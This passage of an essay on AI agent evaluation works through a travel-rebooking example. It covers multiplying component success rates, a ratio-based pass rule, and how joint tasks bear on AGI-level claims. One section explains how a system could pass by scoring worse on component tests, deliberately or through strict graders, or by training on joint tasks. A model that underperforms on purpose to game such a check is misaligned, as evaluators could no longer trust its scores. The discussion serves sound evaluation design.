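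The test still has to distinguish failing to notice that a search is needed from searching badly. The simplest way is to add one line to the joint task, "check your notes about this traveller". If success rises to about 0.54, the assistant could already find the remark but didn't search for it without being told. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that this is a common problem. When requests were vaguer and agents had to decide for themselves when to search, those with advanced memory systems searched at all in only 57% of sessions on average. The share of tool sessions that the agent harness Hermes completed fell from 26% to 10%, though the vaguer requests may explain some of that drop.

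### When a trip needs four memories

Suppose that an auditor rereads the joint trips and finds that each depends on four old remarks instead of one. The traveller can't manage stairs, won't fly with a certain airline, has a colleague with a nut allergy and must be home by six on Sunday. If the assistant recalls each of these with a probability of 0.80, independently of the others, the expected joint rate is

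0.90 × 0.80⁴ × 0.75 = 0.28

The assistant's 0.35 is now better than expected, so there is no longer an apparent failure of integration. Three remarks would be enough to remove it, since the product would then be almost exactly 0.35. The diagnosis no longer holds either. The assistant completes 60% of trips when it is given all the remarks, so it should complete about 25% without help when it has four to recall.

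The number of remarks isn't enough to predict the expected rate, however, because recall of the four may not be independent. If one search brings up the traveller's whole file, the assistant has either all four remarks or none, and the expected rate goes back to 0.54. The only safe solution is to measure how often the assistant recalls all four. The memory test should ask for as many remarks as a joint trip needs and give credit only for a complete answer. That rate could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, and it goes into the product once.

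The same difficulty affects published results. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* counts a model as able to do the parts only if it solves every listed step, so a more detailed list makes the standard stricter. The paper therefore compares types of failure only between lists with similar levels of detail. Qin and colleagues tested a system with separate stores for facts about the user and for procedures. It completed about 85% of the requirements in tasks that needed one kind of memory and 78% in tasks that needed both, which they take as evidence that separate stores aren't enough. They may be right, but two abilities that each work 85% of the time would, if independent, both work only 72% of the time, so a fall of seven points needn't mean that the system combines them badly. This comparison is rough because the figures are shares of requirements met. Even when the researchers supplied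 the correct memories, scores were a little lower on the tasks that needed both kinds, so those tasks were probably harder in other ways.

### A pass rule

A system shouldn't pass just because its shortfall isn't statistically clear, since that would make smaller tests easier to pass. With 20 trips per test and the same success rates, the interval for the assistant's shortfall would run from −0.10 to 0.48, and the assistant would pass because that interval includes zero.

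*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes the opposite approach, which is to fix in advance how large a difference is still acceptable and require the data to exclude anything larger. For the trips, a system could pass if it meets two conditions:

- Its success rate on each component test is at least 0.70.
- Its joint success rate divided by the product is at least 0.80, even at the lower end of the 95% interval.

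The assistant's ratio is 0.65 (0.52 to 0.81), so it fails. People's ratio is 0.97, and the lower end of its range is 0.80, so they only just pass. With 200 trips per test, even an assistant that combined its abilities perfectly would fail more than a quarter of the time. Using about 330 trips would reduce that to a tenth of the time.

The drift paper also tests its own method on cases with known answers, and an evaluator can do the same with the trip test. The evaluator can first run the test twice on the same assistant and check that the results differ by no more than the expected error. The evaluator can then take a system that passes the test and secretly switch off its access to the travellers' histories in a random 30% of joint trips. If the system still passes, the test isn't sensitive enough to use.

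The two thresholds are arbitrary. If the second were 0.50, the assistant would pass. Basing the second threshold on people's results would be more principled, but someone would still have to decide how far below those results a system could score and still pass.

### Passing without better integration

A system can improve its ratio by doing worse on the component tests. If the assistant got half of the memory questions wrong, its product would fall to 0.34 and its ratio would rise to 1.04, with a lower end of 0.81, so it would meet the second condition without handling trips any better. The minimum of 0.70 for each component rules out this case but not smaller drops in score. An assistant with a true memory rate of 0.95 that scored only 0.80 would still clear the minimum, and its expected joint rate would be 0.54 instead of 0.64.

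A developer could arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. A grader that expects "no stairs" might reject a full sentence with the same meaning. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, an AI judge accepted 12.7% of a sample of 997 responses that the automatic checker had rejected. When the researchers examined 34 disagreements, they traced about two-thirds to an overly strict checker or a faulty reference answer. Testing each component with several answer formats and taking the system's best score would reduce both problems.

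Training on joint tasks can also inflate the ratio. *AgentCoMa* reports signs that questions mixing commonsense and arithmetic are relatively rare in training data, which may be part of the reason models do badly on them. A developer could generate thousands of cancelled trips, and an assistant trained on them might learn to search its notes whenever a flight is cancelled. That would help travellers, and it would be unfair to call it cheating, but the assistant might still not search its notes when a clinic moves an appointment. A second joint task, from a field the developer didn't know would be tested and with its own component tests, would show whether the improvement carries over.

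### What the result adds to an AGI level

Suppose the assistant's developer claims it has reached the Competent level in Google DeepMind's grid. The component tests seem to support the claim, since the assistant does at least as well as people on all three. But those tests can't show that it completes 13 percentage points fewer trips than people do (3 to 23) on the joint task.

A low ratio shouldn't block the claim. A system that scores 0.98 on each component and completes 70% of the joint trips has a product of 0.94 and a ratio of 0.74. It fails the rule, yet it completes far more trips than people, who manage 48%. AGI levels describe what a system can do compared with people, so it would be odd to deny this system a level because it could have done even better. Conversely, a system that scores 0.70 on each component and completes 34% of the joint trips combines its abilities almost perfectly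 and would pass a large enough test, but it does much worse than people.

The joint success rate would work better as a condition for awarding a level, because it can be compared directly with the human standard that the level names. But failing one kind of task isn't enough reason to refuse a system a level that covers most cognitive work. A reasonable rule would require joint tasks from perhaps ten fields and specify in advance how many of them a system must do as well as the comparison group. The ratio would appear beside the level, to explain a failure and show developers whether a better memory or a better planner would help.

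The human results are not yet enough to assign a level, because the Competent level refers to the median skilled adult, and finding that median requires an individual score for each person in the comparison group. *AgentCoMa* gave its 45 participants 12 questions each. That is enough for an average but not for a median or a percentile, because a score based on 12 trips has a standard error of about 14 points. Giving each person 50 trips would halve that error.

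A joint task would also supply the success rate and comparison group missing from OpenAI's third stage, agents. The OECD rates abilities separately, and it could use such a task to check whether one system can combine them.

For now, evaluators should report even the joint result beside a claimed level, not use it to reject the claim. Nobody has shown that such tests predict performance at real work, or that different evaluators' tests would give similar results. A joint success rate and a human baseline would still make a claim such as Brockman's for GPT-6 Astra much easier to judge.

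A company can decide how much autonomy to give its assistant without waiting for any of this. If 65% of rebooked trips go wrong, the traveller should see the new itinerary before anyone pays for it, regardless of what causes the failures or what level the developer claims.
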